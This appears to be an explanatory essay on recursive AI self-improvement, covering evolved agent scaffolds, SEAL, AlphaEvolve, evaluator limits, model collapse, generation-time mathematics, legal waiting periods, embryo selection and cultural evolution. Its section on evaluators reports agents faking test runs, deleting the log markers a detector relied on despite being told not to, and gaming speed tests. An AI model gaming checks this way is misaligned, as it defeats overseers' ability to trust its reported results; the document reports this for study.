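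One change made the agent pursue several approaches in parallel instead of always refining the one with the highest score. Another replaced the full history of earlier attempts with a short summary, which typically made prompts 7 to 50 times shorter. With shorter prompts, the agent can make more attempts on a fixed budget.

Despite the paper's title, Weco's human-made agent, rather than the improved agents, wrote all 99 rewrites in this run. The run therefore resembles the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine in which the first agent makes every change, and it can't show whether one gain helps to produce the next.

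Srikanth and colleagues checked this separately in what they call an ignition test. They put the best agent from the first half of the run in charge of the outer loop for three runs of 50 steps, and the human-made agent in charge for three other runs from the same starting point. The average final grades were 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the human-made one. The evolved agent may have been faster, since it got close to its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-made agent. They call the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs and the results varied a lot between runs.

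There is thus much stronger evidence so far that AI systems can become better agents than that they can become better at making improvements. In their survey of the wider field, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that some systems have become better at producing updates in limited settings, but that nobody has yet shown self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

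### Weights

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEAL, a method that changes the model itself, rather than the scaffold around it, by letting the model write material for its own training.

In the main experiment, a model with 7 billion weights reads a short factual passage and lists the passage's implications. A standard program then trains the model on the passage and the list, which changes its weights. The retrained model answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and its score measures how useful the list was.

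Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to write the kind of notes that led to good answers. During this stage, the system keeps only the improvement in note-writing and discards the weight changes from individual passages.

The table shows the percentage of questions that the model answered correctly after training on one passage, or on 200 passages together.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
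|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's notes, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and the model's notes, after reinforcement learning (SEAL) | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The rise from 39.7% to 47.0% is a real improvement in the model's ability to improve itself, because the model had learned to write better training material. With 200 passages, the rise was only 2.8 points. The improvement came from two rounds of a training procedure that people designed, and further rounds brought diminishing returns. Learning more facts from passages doesn't obviously make the model better at writing notes, so the self-improvement loop is weak.

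SEAL also let a smaller model choose settings for its own training on visual puzzles. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 20% to 72.5%. The test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected because the model could solve them with the right settings. With settings chosen by people, the model solved all eight.

Another problem was that, as the model trained on one passage after another, its scores on the earlier passages gradually fell. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it means that part of each new gain only makes up for what the model has lost.

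The model in SEAL could choose what to learn from and, in the puzzle experiment, some training settings, such as the number of passes through the data. It couldn't change the rule that turns training data into new weights. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, but so many programs are possible that such edits are hard to construct and test. SEAL also needed people to supply questions with correct answers.

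### The training pipeline

An AI system can also improve the process that produces its successor. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system of the same name that did this on a small scale. The system keeps a collection of programs, uses language models to modify some of the better ones, and scores the results automatically. It builds later changes on the high-scoring programs, but keeps some variety in the collection so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too early.

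AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel, a small and heavily used piece of code, in the software that trains Google's Gemini models. AlphaEvolve itself runs on a Gemini model, so it helped to train its own successor. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the kernel became 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training time by 1%.

These two numbers imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have shortened training by only about 5%. For the 1% saving to sustain a self-improvement loop by itself, 1% more training would have to make AlphaEvolve good enough to find another 1% saving that it would otherwise have missed. Novikov and colleagues don't claim anything like this.

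AlphaEvolve made other contributions to the same process. Google Cloud says that AlphaEvolve's improved job scheduling recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. According to Google DeepMind, automated experiments also cut kernel optimisation from weeks of expert work to days. This speedup makes later improvements easier to find, but the comparison is with human engineers, not with an earlier version of AlphaEvolve.

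People still control the most important parts of the process. They choose the problem, provide a first program and, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), typically supply the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

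### Changing weights without understanding them

A developer can read every weight in a model exactly, which no neuroscientist can do for the connections in a living brain. But a single weight means little by itself, because a model's knowledge is spread over many weights, each of which can affect many answers. Some researchers have tried to find and edit the weights behind individual facts, but nobody can tell from reading a model's weights which ones to change to make it a better scientist.

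The model in SEAL has no better view of its own workings than a person does. Its weights are never part of its input, and Zweiger and colleagues say that putting them into its prompt would be infeasible. It changes them by choosing what to train on, roughly as a pianist changes her brain by choosing what to practise.

An AI system can practise under much better conditions than a person can, though. In the puzzle experiment, SEAL trained 15 versions of the model for each training task, all from the same starting point, and learned from the changes that worked. A student can't revise for an exam in 15 different ways from the same starting point and compare the results. Being able to copy and restore a model makes trial and error far more useful, even if nobody understands why a change works.

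Program code is easier to understand than weights, but automated improvement can make it harder to follow. Srikanth and colleagues found their evolved agents complex and couldn't tell which parts were responsible for the gains. One addition, a scoring rule meant to avoid lucky results, never changed the agent's choice when they replayed it on the benchmark runs. If useless parts like this accumulate, later changes may become harder, as they often do in old software that people wrote.

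### Is there a threshold of introspection?

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) suspect that limited self-knowledge is a fundamental barrier to sustained recursive self-improvement. They argue that such improvement may require introspection, which they define as a system's ability to simulate its own operations and work out what to change.

In the late 1940s, John von Neumann studied why machines usually make things simpler than themselves, while living things can have offspring as complex as they are and evolution has produced more complex ones. He suggested that machines above a critical level of complexity can build others at least as complex as themselves, while those below it build only simpler ones. He also concluded that a self-reproducing machine needs a description of itself in addition to its working parts.

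Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result in the theory of computation, shows that a program can contain a full description of itself without an endless series of descriptions inside descriptions. The simplest example is a quine, a program that prints its own source code without reading it from a file. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang use the same technique to construct a program that simulates itself and can modify its own code.

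The paper describes current language models as having only "quasi-introspection". They can monitor some of what they do, but there is no evidence that they have complete access to their own workings. The paper treats the threshold as a hypothesis and offers no measure of a model's complexity. It accepts that a useful self-description might be much shorter than a full list of weights, and says that Kleene's theorem alone doesn't show that today's models fall below the threshold.

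Von Neumann's analogy gives limited support to the hypothesis. A self-reproducing machine has to copy and follow its description, but it doesn't have to understand it. Cells, for example, copy their DNA with no understanding of what the genes do. If access to a copyable description were enough, AI systems would already meet the condition, because a computer can copy a model's weights perfectly.

Improvement doesn't seem to require much introspection. A neural network can get better through training without understanding how it works. Evolution produced the human brain through a process that involves no understanding at all. Engineers have made each generation of language models better than the last without understanding their own brains, and while only partly understanding the models' weights.

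Introspection would probably still help. AIDE² tried 99 rewrites to find seven worth keeping, and a system that could predict the effects of a change might need far fewer attempts, so each round of improvement would take fewer resources. This is a good reason to expect faster progress above the threshold, but weak evidence that progress must stop below it.

### The evaluator as the limit

A system that works by trial and error depends heavily on its evaluator, which is the test, person or program that decides whether a change is an improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that the evaluator was the common bottleneck. It ranks evaluators by reliability, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's unaided opinion of its own work at the bottom. Researchers have demonstrated stronger self-improvement in systems with better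 evaluators.

The process can work well when the evaluator is reliable, as in mathematics. Since 1969, the best general method for multiplying two 4 × 4 tables of numbers had needed 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48 and also works with complex numbers. The *AlphaEvolve* paper explains that the evaluator rounded the numbers in each proposed method to the nearest whole or half number, so that approximately correct methods couldn't pass.

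Most goals are harder to check, so a system can raise its score without doing what its designers wanted. The Darwin Gödel Machine did this in a side experiment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes made up a test run and its results instead of running the tests. The researchers asked the system to fix this and detected fake runs using markers that the agent's code added to the log whenever it used a real tool.

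One agent in that experiment got a perfect score after only two changes. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, so the detector could no longer find anything wrong. It had been told to leave the markers alone. Another agent made real progress on the problem but scored lower, 1.67 out of 2. The first agent gamed the detector even though the agents couldn't see the detection code, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that gaming was more common when they could.

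Self-improvement doesn't always make gaming worse. Srikanth and colleagues had their agents speed up small pieces of code, then checked whether the gains held when the code ran inside a real training program. The share of cases in which the agents gamed the test fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% for the last, although the grade didn't directly reward this. The human-made agent gamed the test in 39% of cases, but with only 38 cases, the difference between it and the last agent is about three cases.

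The same project also shows how hard it is to keep an evaluator out of an agent's reach. One scoring program had a bug that made it crash on every test case if a single one failed. The final version of the agent included a patch for this bug. The repair was legitimate, but an agent with that kind of access might also be able to weaken its evaluator.

Luck is a less obvious problem. Suppose 99 rewrites are all exactly as good as the original, but the test is noisy. The best score will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the true value, so a system that keeps the top-scoring rewrite will seem to have improved when it hasn't. The Darwin Gödel Machine's results on Polyglot may be an example. The first agent scored about 14% on both the small set of tasks used during the search and the full benchmark, while the best agent scored 38.0% on the small set but only 30.7% on the full benchmark.

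An AI system could evaluate its own work, but its judgement may share the work's faults. If a model has learned something false, it may repeat the error in an answer and then rate that answer as correct. Training on that rating makes the error more likely next time. A 2024 study by Huang and colleagues found that language models largely failed to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes made it worse.

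Models have improved a great deal since then, so the size of this effect may well have changed. Self-checking can also work when the criterion is simple and explicit. For example, a model can reread its essay to check that it covered every point on a list. Chen and colleagues report that almost all of the newer systems in their survey still use some outside check, such as running the code or looking up the facts.

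A system could also try to improve its evaluator, and some researchers are developing agents and evaluators together. But then something has to check whether the new evaluator is better than the old one. Eventually, that check has to come from outside the self-improvement loop, through a proof, an experiment or human judgement. Human scientists depend on outside checks too.

### Decay without an outside signal

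A model that trains on its own output can get worse even if it makes no errors of judgement. Suppose a rare word makes up one in every 1,000 words of a text. A model learns this frequency perfectly and writes 1,000 new words at random. The rare word has a 37% chance of not appearing in them. If it doesn't appear and the next model trains only on this new text, that model never learns the word, and neither does any model trained the same way after it.

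Rare facts, unusual styles and uncommon ways of solving a problem can be lost in the same way. Each generation loses a few and cannot recover them, so the output becomes less varied. Researchers call this model collapse. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang cite Shumailov and colleagues (2024), who described the process, and Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), who found that even a tiny share of synthetic data can stop a larger training set from improving performance.

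Human culture is partly protected from this kind of decay because people learn from the physical world as well as from each other. By dealing with it directly, they can discover their mistakes and learn things their teachers left out.

### What the impossibility results assume

Some of these results don't rule out recursive self-improvement, even though they sound as if they do. Gödel's theorem limits a machine that changes itself only when it can prove the change will help. A machine that relies on good evidence can make changes without such proof, though it will sometimes be wrong.

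Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also prove that improvement is undecidable in general, meaning no program can always tell whether a change to another program makes it better. Suppose a change makes an agent first run some program P, and then do its job faster than before. The change helps if P finishes quickly, and ruins the agent if P runs forever. A program that could always judge such changes correctly could also tell whether any given program will ever stop, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

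This undecidability result assumes that the judge must handle every possible program, never make a mistake, and allow for programs that run forever. Real developers don't need any of this. They can set a time limit and discard whatever hasn't finished, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. Undecidability also applies to human programmers, who have still been improving software for decades.

The results on model collapse assume that a model's output goes back into training without an outside signal that separates good examples from bad ones. They are a serious warning about fully closed loops and careless use of AI-written text, but they don't rule out a model learning from its own work. SEAL's model improved after training on notes it had written, because scores on questions with known answers determined which kinds of notes it learned to write.

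## How long one round of improvement takes

Weco's automated system tried 99 rewrites of its research agent in eight days, about one every two hours. Parents who hope their children will be better scientists than they are have to wait 25 years or more to find out. In that time, a two-hour round can be repeated more than 100,000 times.

The generation time of an improvement loop is the time it takes to go around the loop once. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, takes the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. In a population, it is the average age of parents when their children are born. In a reactor, it is the average time from one fission to the next. Delayed neutrons lengthen that average, which is why the reaction in Fermi's pile grew so much more slowly than it would have on prompt neutrons alone at the same k.

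Doubling time, which is how long a system takes to double its ability, depends on both how long each round takes (the generation time) and how much each round multiplies ability. If a round takes time T and multiplies ability by g, the doubling time is T ÷ log₂(g). A loop that doubles ability every second therefore has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two seconds.

Progress can speed up because rounds get shorter or because each round achieves more, and the two are easy to confuse. OpenAI recently published a measure of how badly 13 of its models predict text from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this measure has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Either could explain the faster fall. A forum commenter, gw (2026), suspects in *gw's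 Shortform* that each round now achieves more, because OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once.

### Selection over human generations

Animal breeders use a simple formula, the breeder's equation, to predict how much one generation of selection will achieve:

R = h²S

S is the difference between the average of the chosen parents and the average of the whole population. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from the added-up effects of individual genes. The response, R, is how far the next generation's average moves.

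Suppose only people with above-average IQs have children. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so the parents average about 112 and S is 12. If the heritability is 0.5, R is 0.5 × 12, or 6, and the children average 106. Parents don't pass on the rest of their advantage because it came from things like upbringing, luck and particular combinations of genes that break up in the next generation.

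At 6 points a generation, a gain of 100 points takes just under 17 generations, or about 470 years if a generation is 28 years. Estimates of the heritability of intelligence vary a lot, and a value of 0.3 would increase the time to almost 780 years.

The example rests on strong assumptions, starting with everyone below the average remaining childless for almost five centuries. Heritability and the spread of scores have to stay the same, although selection tends to reduce genetic variation, and schooling and nutrition can't get worse. The genes' effects also have to keep adding up far beyond the range found in living people. Maize breeding gives that last assumption some support. Plant breeders in Illinois began selecting maize for oil content in 1896, and in about 100 generations they raised it from roughly 5% to more than 20%. But a score of 200 has no clear meaning on a test that works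 by comparing people with one another.

Even under these assumptions, progress doesn't speed up. Each generation adds the same 6 points and takes the same 28 years. Progress would speed up only if the cleverer children found a better method of selection.

### Choosing embryos

Embryo selection may be such a method. During fertility treatment, a clinic can fertilise several eggs, test each embryo's DNA and implant the one with the highest polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. In 2014, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated how much a couple could gain by choosing the embryo with the best score for intelligence.

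| Embryos to choose from | Average gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 |

These numbers are based on a standard deviation of 7.5 points in genetic potential among one couple's embryos, and on a test that measures this potential accurately. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain from choosing the best of ten embryos is about 11.5 points (1.54 × 7.5). Choosing from 1,000 embryos instead of 10 only about doubles the gain.

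Real scores are much less accurate. In 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points with the technology of the time. They found that better scores help more than extra embryos. The gain grows with the square root of the variation a score explains, so a score that explains four times as much doubles the gain. Some American companies now sell intelligence scores for embryos, but even a perfect score wouldn't shorten the generation time. At 11.5 points every 28 years, a gain of 100 points would take about 240 years.

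Shulman and Bostrom also considered shortening each round through iterated embryo selection. A laboratory would pick the best embryos, take stem cells from them, turn the cells into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make new embryos to choose from. No child would have to be born between rounds. If a round took six months, ten rounds would take five years. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing one embryo in ten for ten rounds would add less than 130 IQ points, because returns would diminish.

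The hard part is making the eggs and sperm. Japanese researchers have grown mouse eggs from stem cells and bred healthy mice from them, but human eggs have proved much harder to grow.

Iterated selection might produce an enormous gain per round, but it would speed up selection much more than self-improvement. The selected embryos would have to be born, grow up and go to school before they could improve the method. Five years in the laboratory plus 25 years of growing up is 30 years, slightly longer than an ordinary generation.

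There are also legal and ethical barriers. British law lets clinics test embryos only for serious medical conditions and doesn't allow them to use laboratory-grown eggs or sperm in treatment, though the United States leaves most of these decisions to clinics and parents. A genetic variant that raises test scores may also raise the risk of a disease. The children can't consent, rich families would probably benefit first, and governments have forcibly sterilised people in the name of better heredity. A mistake might take decades to show up, and nobody could undo it.

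### How long AI's loops take

AI has no single generation time, because developers can improve several parts of a system. The table gives rough times for one round of each kind of change.

| What changes | Time for one round |
|---|---|
| Agent scaffold | Seconds to hours |
| Weights, through a small fine-tuning run | Under a minute to days |
| Weights, through a full pretraining run | 3 to 4 months |
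| AI chips | About a year between generations, several years to design each one |
| The machines that make the chips | Decades |

Ord says one round of improvement can take anywhere from seconds, for designing a better scaffold, to decades, for designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on chips. Testing a change can take much longer than making it, which is why Weco's system took about two hours per rewrite. In the SEAL experiments, fine-tuning a model on one set of notes and testing it took 30 to 45 seconds.

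Estimates of how long the largest training runs take have changed little. The research organisation Forethought put the figure at about three months in March 2025, and gw cited outside estimates of three to four months in November 2026. A full round also includes finding the improvements that go into the next model. gw guesses from the labels on OpenAI's chart that five to six months passed between two of the company's recent pretrained models, compared with a usual gap of one to two years between frontier models in early 2025. The full round may have become much shorter, but the recent figure is a guess about a single pair of models.

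Release dates are a poor substitute for measuring how long one round of improvement takes. 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites a count in which OpenAI and Anthropic together released a major model every 73 days in 2023 and every 18 days in 2026. But the two companies work in parallel, and one company can release several models based on the same pretraining run, so the time between releases can be much shorter than the time it takes to develop each model.

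Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Outsiders now have to infer them from charts and announcements.

Ord thinks the shortest loops are very unlikely to produce runaway improvement without the slower ones, because each short loop changes only a small part of the system. An agent that redesigns its scaffold every few seconds would probably soon find most of the improvements that help its fixed model. It would then have to wait for a better model.

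### What happens when the loop gets shorter

In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a simple way in which a self-improvement loop could keep getting shorter. Suppose that engineers double the speed of computers every two years. AI systems then take over the engineers' work. After the first doubling, these systems run twice as fast, so they finish the next doubling in one year. They need six months for the one after that, then three months, and so on. The times are

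2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The sum never passes 4, however many terms it has. In the model, infinitely many doublings therefore fit into four years, and computing speed becomes infinite at the end of year 4. Mathematicians call this a singularity. On a graph, it appears as a vertical asymptote, a line that the curve gets ever closer to but never touches.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make the new chips.

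| Doublings completed | Speed compared with the start | Year reached with no minimum | Year reached with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4× | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8× | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16× | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 32× | 3.875 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024× | 3.996 | 5.25 |
| 20 | about 1 million× | 3.999996 | 7.75 |

With the minimum, the loop settles at four doublings a year and there is no singularity. Growth is then exponential, with computers becoming 16 times faster every year.

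Solomonoff's model leaves out a lot. Each doubling of chip performance has needed more researchers and money than the last, and physics limits how fast a chip can be. Ord still finds the model useful because it shows what has to shrink for a singularity to happen.

Ord proves a general version of this result. Let Tₙ be the time taken by round n and ΔAₙ the ability gained in that round. Ability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if:

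1. the sum of all the Tₙ is finite, so infinitely many rounds fit into a limited time; and
2. the sum of all the ΔAₙ is infinite, so ability doesn't level off below some ceiling.

If only finitely many rounds of improvement fit before a given date, and each adds a finite amount, ability is still finite on that date. If infinitely many rounds fit but their gains have a finite sum, ability never rises by more than that sum. If infinitely many rounds fit and their gains have no finite sum, ability passes every finite level before that date.

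Even if each round is shorter than the last, infinitely many rounds may not fit into a finite time. If the first takes a year, the next half a year, the next a third of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit, and about 12,000 rounds fit into the first ten years. The roboticist Hans Moravec found this case when he extended Solomonoff's model. There is no singularity if the tenth generation of machines is only 10 times as fast as the first and the hundredth 100 times, but there is one if they are 100 and 10,000 times as fast.

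The two conditions are also independent, so even enormous gains can't make up for rounds that don't shrink fast enough. Ord compares two extreme cases. In the first, round n takes 1/n years and multiplies ability, A, by 2^A. Starting from 1, ability rises to 2, 8 and 2,048, and after four rounds and just over two years it has 620 digits, but there is never a singularity. In the second, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to ability. This leads to a singularity after about 100 years, although ability grows by only about 10 units in the first ten.

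Knowing whether a process has a singularity therefore helps little in predicting how fast it will be in the years people care about. Ord doesn't expect a real singularity, because generation times seem very unlikely to approach zero. With a minimum generation time, growth becomes linear if each round adds a fixed amount and exponential if each round adds a fixed percentage. If the percentage keeps rising, growth can be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time.

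Ord finds the middle case quite plausible. Growth would begin at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain, then accelerate as AI took over their work and the loop sped up towards machine speeds. Once the loop could not get any shorter, growth would settle into a new, much faster exponential. It would then level off as AI approached whatever limits its ability.

Even a one-time speedup could be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace never increased again, society would still get a decade's worth of progress every year.

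### Retraining from scratch

The length of a full training run looks like the most serious obstacle to fast self-improvement in software. An AI system might discover a better training method in an afternoon, but training the next model with it takes months.

Forethought's research note *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this objection. It assumes that AI already does all AI research, and measures progress in software doublings, each of which makes AI algorithms twice as efficient. The note estimates very roughly that, if new algorithms took effect immediately, the pace of progress would double after five software doublings.

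When each round of improvement includes retraining, halving the length of a round takes six doublings in efficiency instead of five, a delay of about 20%. Five doublings make research twice as fast, and a sixth can make training twice as fast. Developers normally use a more efficient training method to make a smarter model with the same computing power, but they can instead train an equally smart model with half the computing power. This takes half the time if the work still divides well among the same chips.

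Retraining causes a larger delay if acceleration would otherwise have been very quick. For example, if one software doubling would otherwise be enough to double the pace of progress, two would be needed with retraining.

Forethought also built a spreadsheet model of a more abrupt scenario, in which AI takes over research while training runs are still long. The table shows how many months pass before software efficiency in the spreadsheet model goes to infinity. The first column is the number of software doublings needed to double the pace of progress.

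| Doublings needed | No retraining | First run took 30 days | First run took 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

In the spreadsheet, retraining makes the process take 2 to 3.5 times as long, far more than a 20% increase. The 20% estimate is lower because it assumes that developers gradually shorten their training runs as progress speeds up, so the runs are already short by the time software is improving ten times as fast as in 2025. The spreadsheet starts at that speed but assumes the previous run took 30 or 100 days. How much retraining matters therefore depends a lot on how suddenly AI takes over research.

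Forethought describes the note as rough, and some of its simplifications make retraining look like a bigger obstacle than it is. The 20% estimate treats research and training as separate steps, but developers keep doing research during a training run. Neither model includes improvements that need no retraining, such as better scaffolds or software that runs an existing model more cheaply.

The assumption that training can always get shorter has the opposite effect. Training changes the weights in many small steps, each starting from the result of the last. Developers can spread one step over more chips, but at some point extra chips stop saving much time. If a run couldn't take less than a week, for example, no improvement in algorithms would bring the loop below a week. With a minimum like that, Ord's theorem rules out the spreadsheet's infinite result, so the spreadsheet's "months to infinity"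 are best read as the time until growth becomes too fast for the model to describe.

Retraining therefore seems likely to slow a software loop by months, and to make the fastest scenarios implausible unless training runs get much shorter first. The loop can still accelerate, since cutting each round from four months to one week makes it about 17 times faster, even if rounds can never get shorter than that.

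### A minimum set by law

A government could also set a minimum time for each round. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, included speed limits on recursive self-improvement among five principles for a law on frontier AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposes a pause in AI development but argues that companies need to slow down. He proposes that a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait.

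A waiting period makes each round of improvement longer but doesn't change k, the multiplication factor per round. It works more like the delayed neutrons that kept Fermi's pile slow enough to control. Amodei calls the wait "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", but a control rod in a reactor lowers k.

If every model had to help build the next one, a 60-day wait would allow at most six generations a year and a 90-day wait about four, as in Solomonoff's series with a three-month minimum. While a training run takes three or four months, adding the 60-day wait lengthens the loop by 50–67%. If runs shrank to a week, the same wait would make the loop almost ten times as long.

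But research doesn't stop during the wait, because the company can keep using its previous model. Ord describes this kind of loop with an equation in which the speed of progress today depends on ability at an earlier time. Growth can still be faster than exponential, but with a fixed delay it can't reach a singularity.

In a simple model, such a delay slows fast progress much more than slow progress. Suppose that the speed of research is proportional to the ability of the AI doing it, and that this AI is always two months behind the newest one. If ability would double every 12 months without the delay, it doubles about every 13.3 months with it, because the older AI is nearly as good. If ability would otherwise double every month, doubling takes two months.

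Forecasts of the total delay are nevertheless modest. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested a 60-day wait for each new AI model, using a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, these waits delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months in total.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the group's median estimates for earlier milestones. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Both sets of numbers come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation, and Lifland stresses that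 the uncertainty is high.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland estimates that, if the company kept this up throughout, it would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. Anthropic is also delaying its next pretraining run by six weeks. In Lifland's modelling, this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that estimate is slightly too low. The effect is so small because the company's research continues in the meantime, and the later run can use the results.

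Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait per model generation wholly inadequate. He supposes that dangerous AI is six generations away once recursive self-improvement takes off, in which case the waits would add up to only 12 weeks.

How well a legal minimum wait works would also depend on what counts as a new model. If the wait applied only to a model significantly better than the one before it, a company could make many small improvements and never have to wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes comparing each version with the last model that completed its wait, so that small improvements would eventually add up to enough to require a new wait. The wait would start when the developer sent an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights.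 Until it ended, the developer could use those weights only for safety testing and further training. This would delay a new model's work on its successor, but would not limit how much the model improves before that work begins.

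## How culture improves groups without changing brains

People today have much the same brains as people had 50,000 years ago, but they can cure infections and build computers. They owe this to cultural evolution, which changes knowledge and practices through invention, copying and selective retention, with no change in genes. Culture can also spread much faster than genes because people don't have to wait for a new generation to pass it on. For example, people in a village can learn a better knot from one another in an afternoon.

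### How improvements build up

Suppose a village lives by fishing with nets. Its nets can get better over the generations in four steps:

1. **Invention.** Someone makes a net differently, on purpose or by accident.
2. **Copying with error.** Others learn by watching, and most of them get something slightly wrong.
3. **Selective retention.** Learners prefer to copy whoever catches the most fish, so good changes spread and bad ones tend to die out.
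4. **Recombination.** Someone combines the net with an idea from elsewhere, such as a basket weaver's knot.

After enough repetitions, the village may have a net that no villager could have invented alone. In *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures*, Derex and Mesoudi describe this process as a whole population solving problems over many generations.

Combining existing techniques could in principle make culture improve faster over time, because the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of techniques. Ten techniques make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. But most pairs are useless, and someone has to try them to find the useful ones.

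### When skills grow and when they decay

Copying errors can also destroy a skill. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modelled the opposing effects of these errors and selective retention in a population of N learners. Every learner tries to copy the most skilled person. A typical learner falls short by α, but results vary with a spread β, so a few learners by chance surpass the person they copied.

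The best of N people is on average β(0.577 + ln N) above the typical person, where ln is the natural logarithm. The next generation copies this person and typically loses α. The average skill, z, therefore changes in each generation by

Δz = β(0.577 + ln N) − α

Skill grows only if N is larger than e^(α/β − 0.577). The table applies this condition to four skills, with β set to 1. A larger α means the skill is harder to copy.

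| Typical loss in copying (α) | Learners needed to avoid decay | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84 | +3.9 | +2.3 |
| 7 | 616 | +1.9 | +0.3 |
| 8 | 1,675 | +0.9 | −0.7 |
| 9 | 4,551 | −0.1 | −1.7 |

If the population falls from 4,000 learners to 800, people keep getting better at the easiest skill, but more slowly. A skill with a loss of 8, which had been improving slowly, starts to decline.

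Variation between learners helps in this model because the group improves only if someone surpasses the teacher. If everyone copied perfectly, α and β would both be zero, and the skill would never decay or improve.

The model also gives one reason why culture doesn't produce runaway growth in skill. With a fixed population, each generation adds the same amount of skill as the last, so the return on reinvestment, k, is 1 and the percentage growth rate falls. Doubling the number of learners adds only 0.69β to the gain per generation, however large the population already is. For growth to accelerate, better skills would have to increase later gains, for example by supporting many more people or making copying more accurate.

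### The dispute over Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain the history of Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Aboriginal Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tools. Aboriginal people on the mainland had almost all of these plus hundreds more, including boomerangs, fishing nets and spear-throwers.

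Archaeologists have found signs that Tasmanians once made bone tools and ate fish, but later stopped. At the Rocky Cape site, stone tools outnumbered bone tools three to one 7,000 years ago and fifteen to one 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappear completely. Fish bones vanish from the island's archaeological record about 3,800 years ago, and the Tasmanians whom Europeans met were disgusted by the idea of eating fish.

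Henrich attributes Tasmania's small toolkit to isolation, which left too few people to learn from. He estimates that about 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. Leaving out children and older people, and assuming that men and women learned different skills, he gets a pool of about 800 learners. He doubts that climate was the cause, because the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, lived in a colder but otherwise similar place and had bows, nets and barbed spears. They also stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

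Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) reject this account in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They argue that bone points are the only kind of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end against something rough. The Tasmanians kept making woven baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make, although the model predicts that the hardest skills should be lost first. The evidence on fishing is also uncertain. Henrich mentions a suggestion that the old fish bones came from the stomachs of seals that people had butchered.

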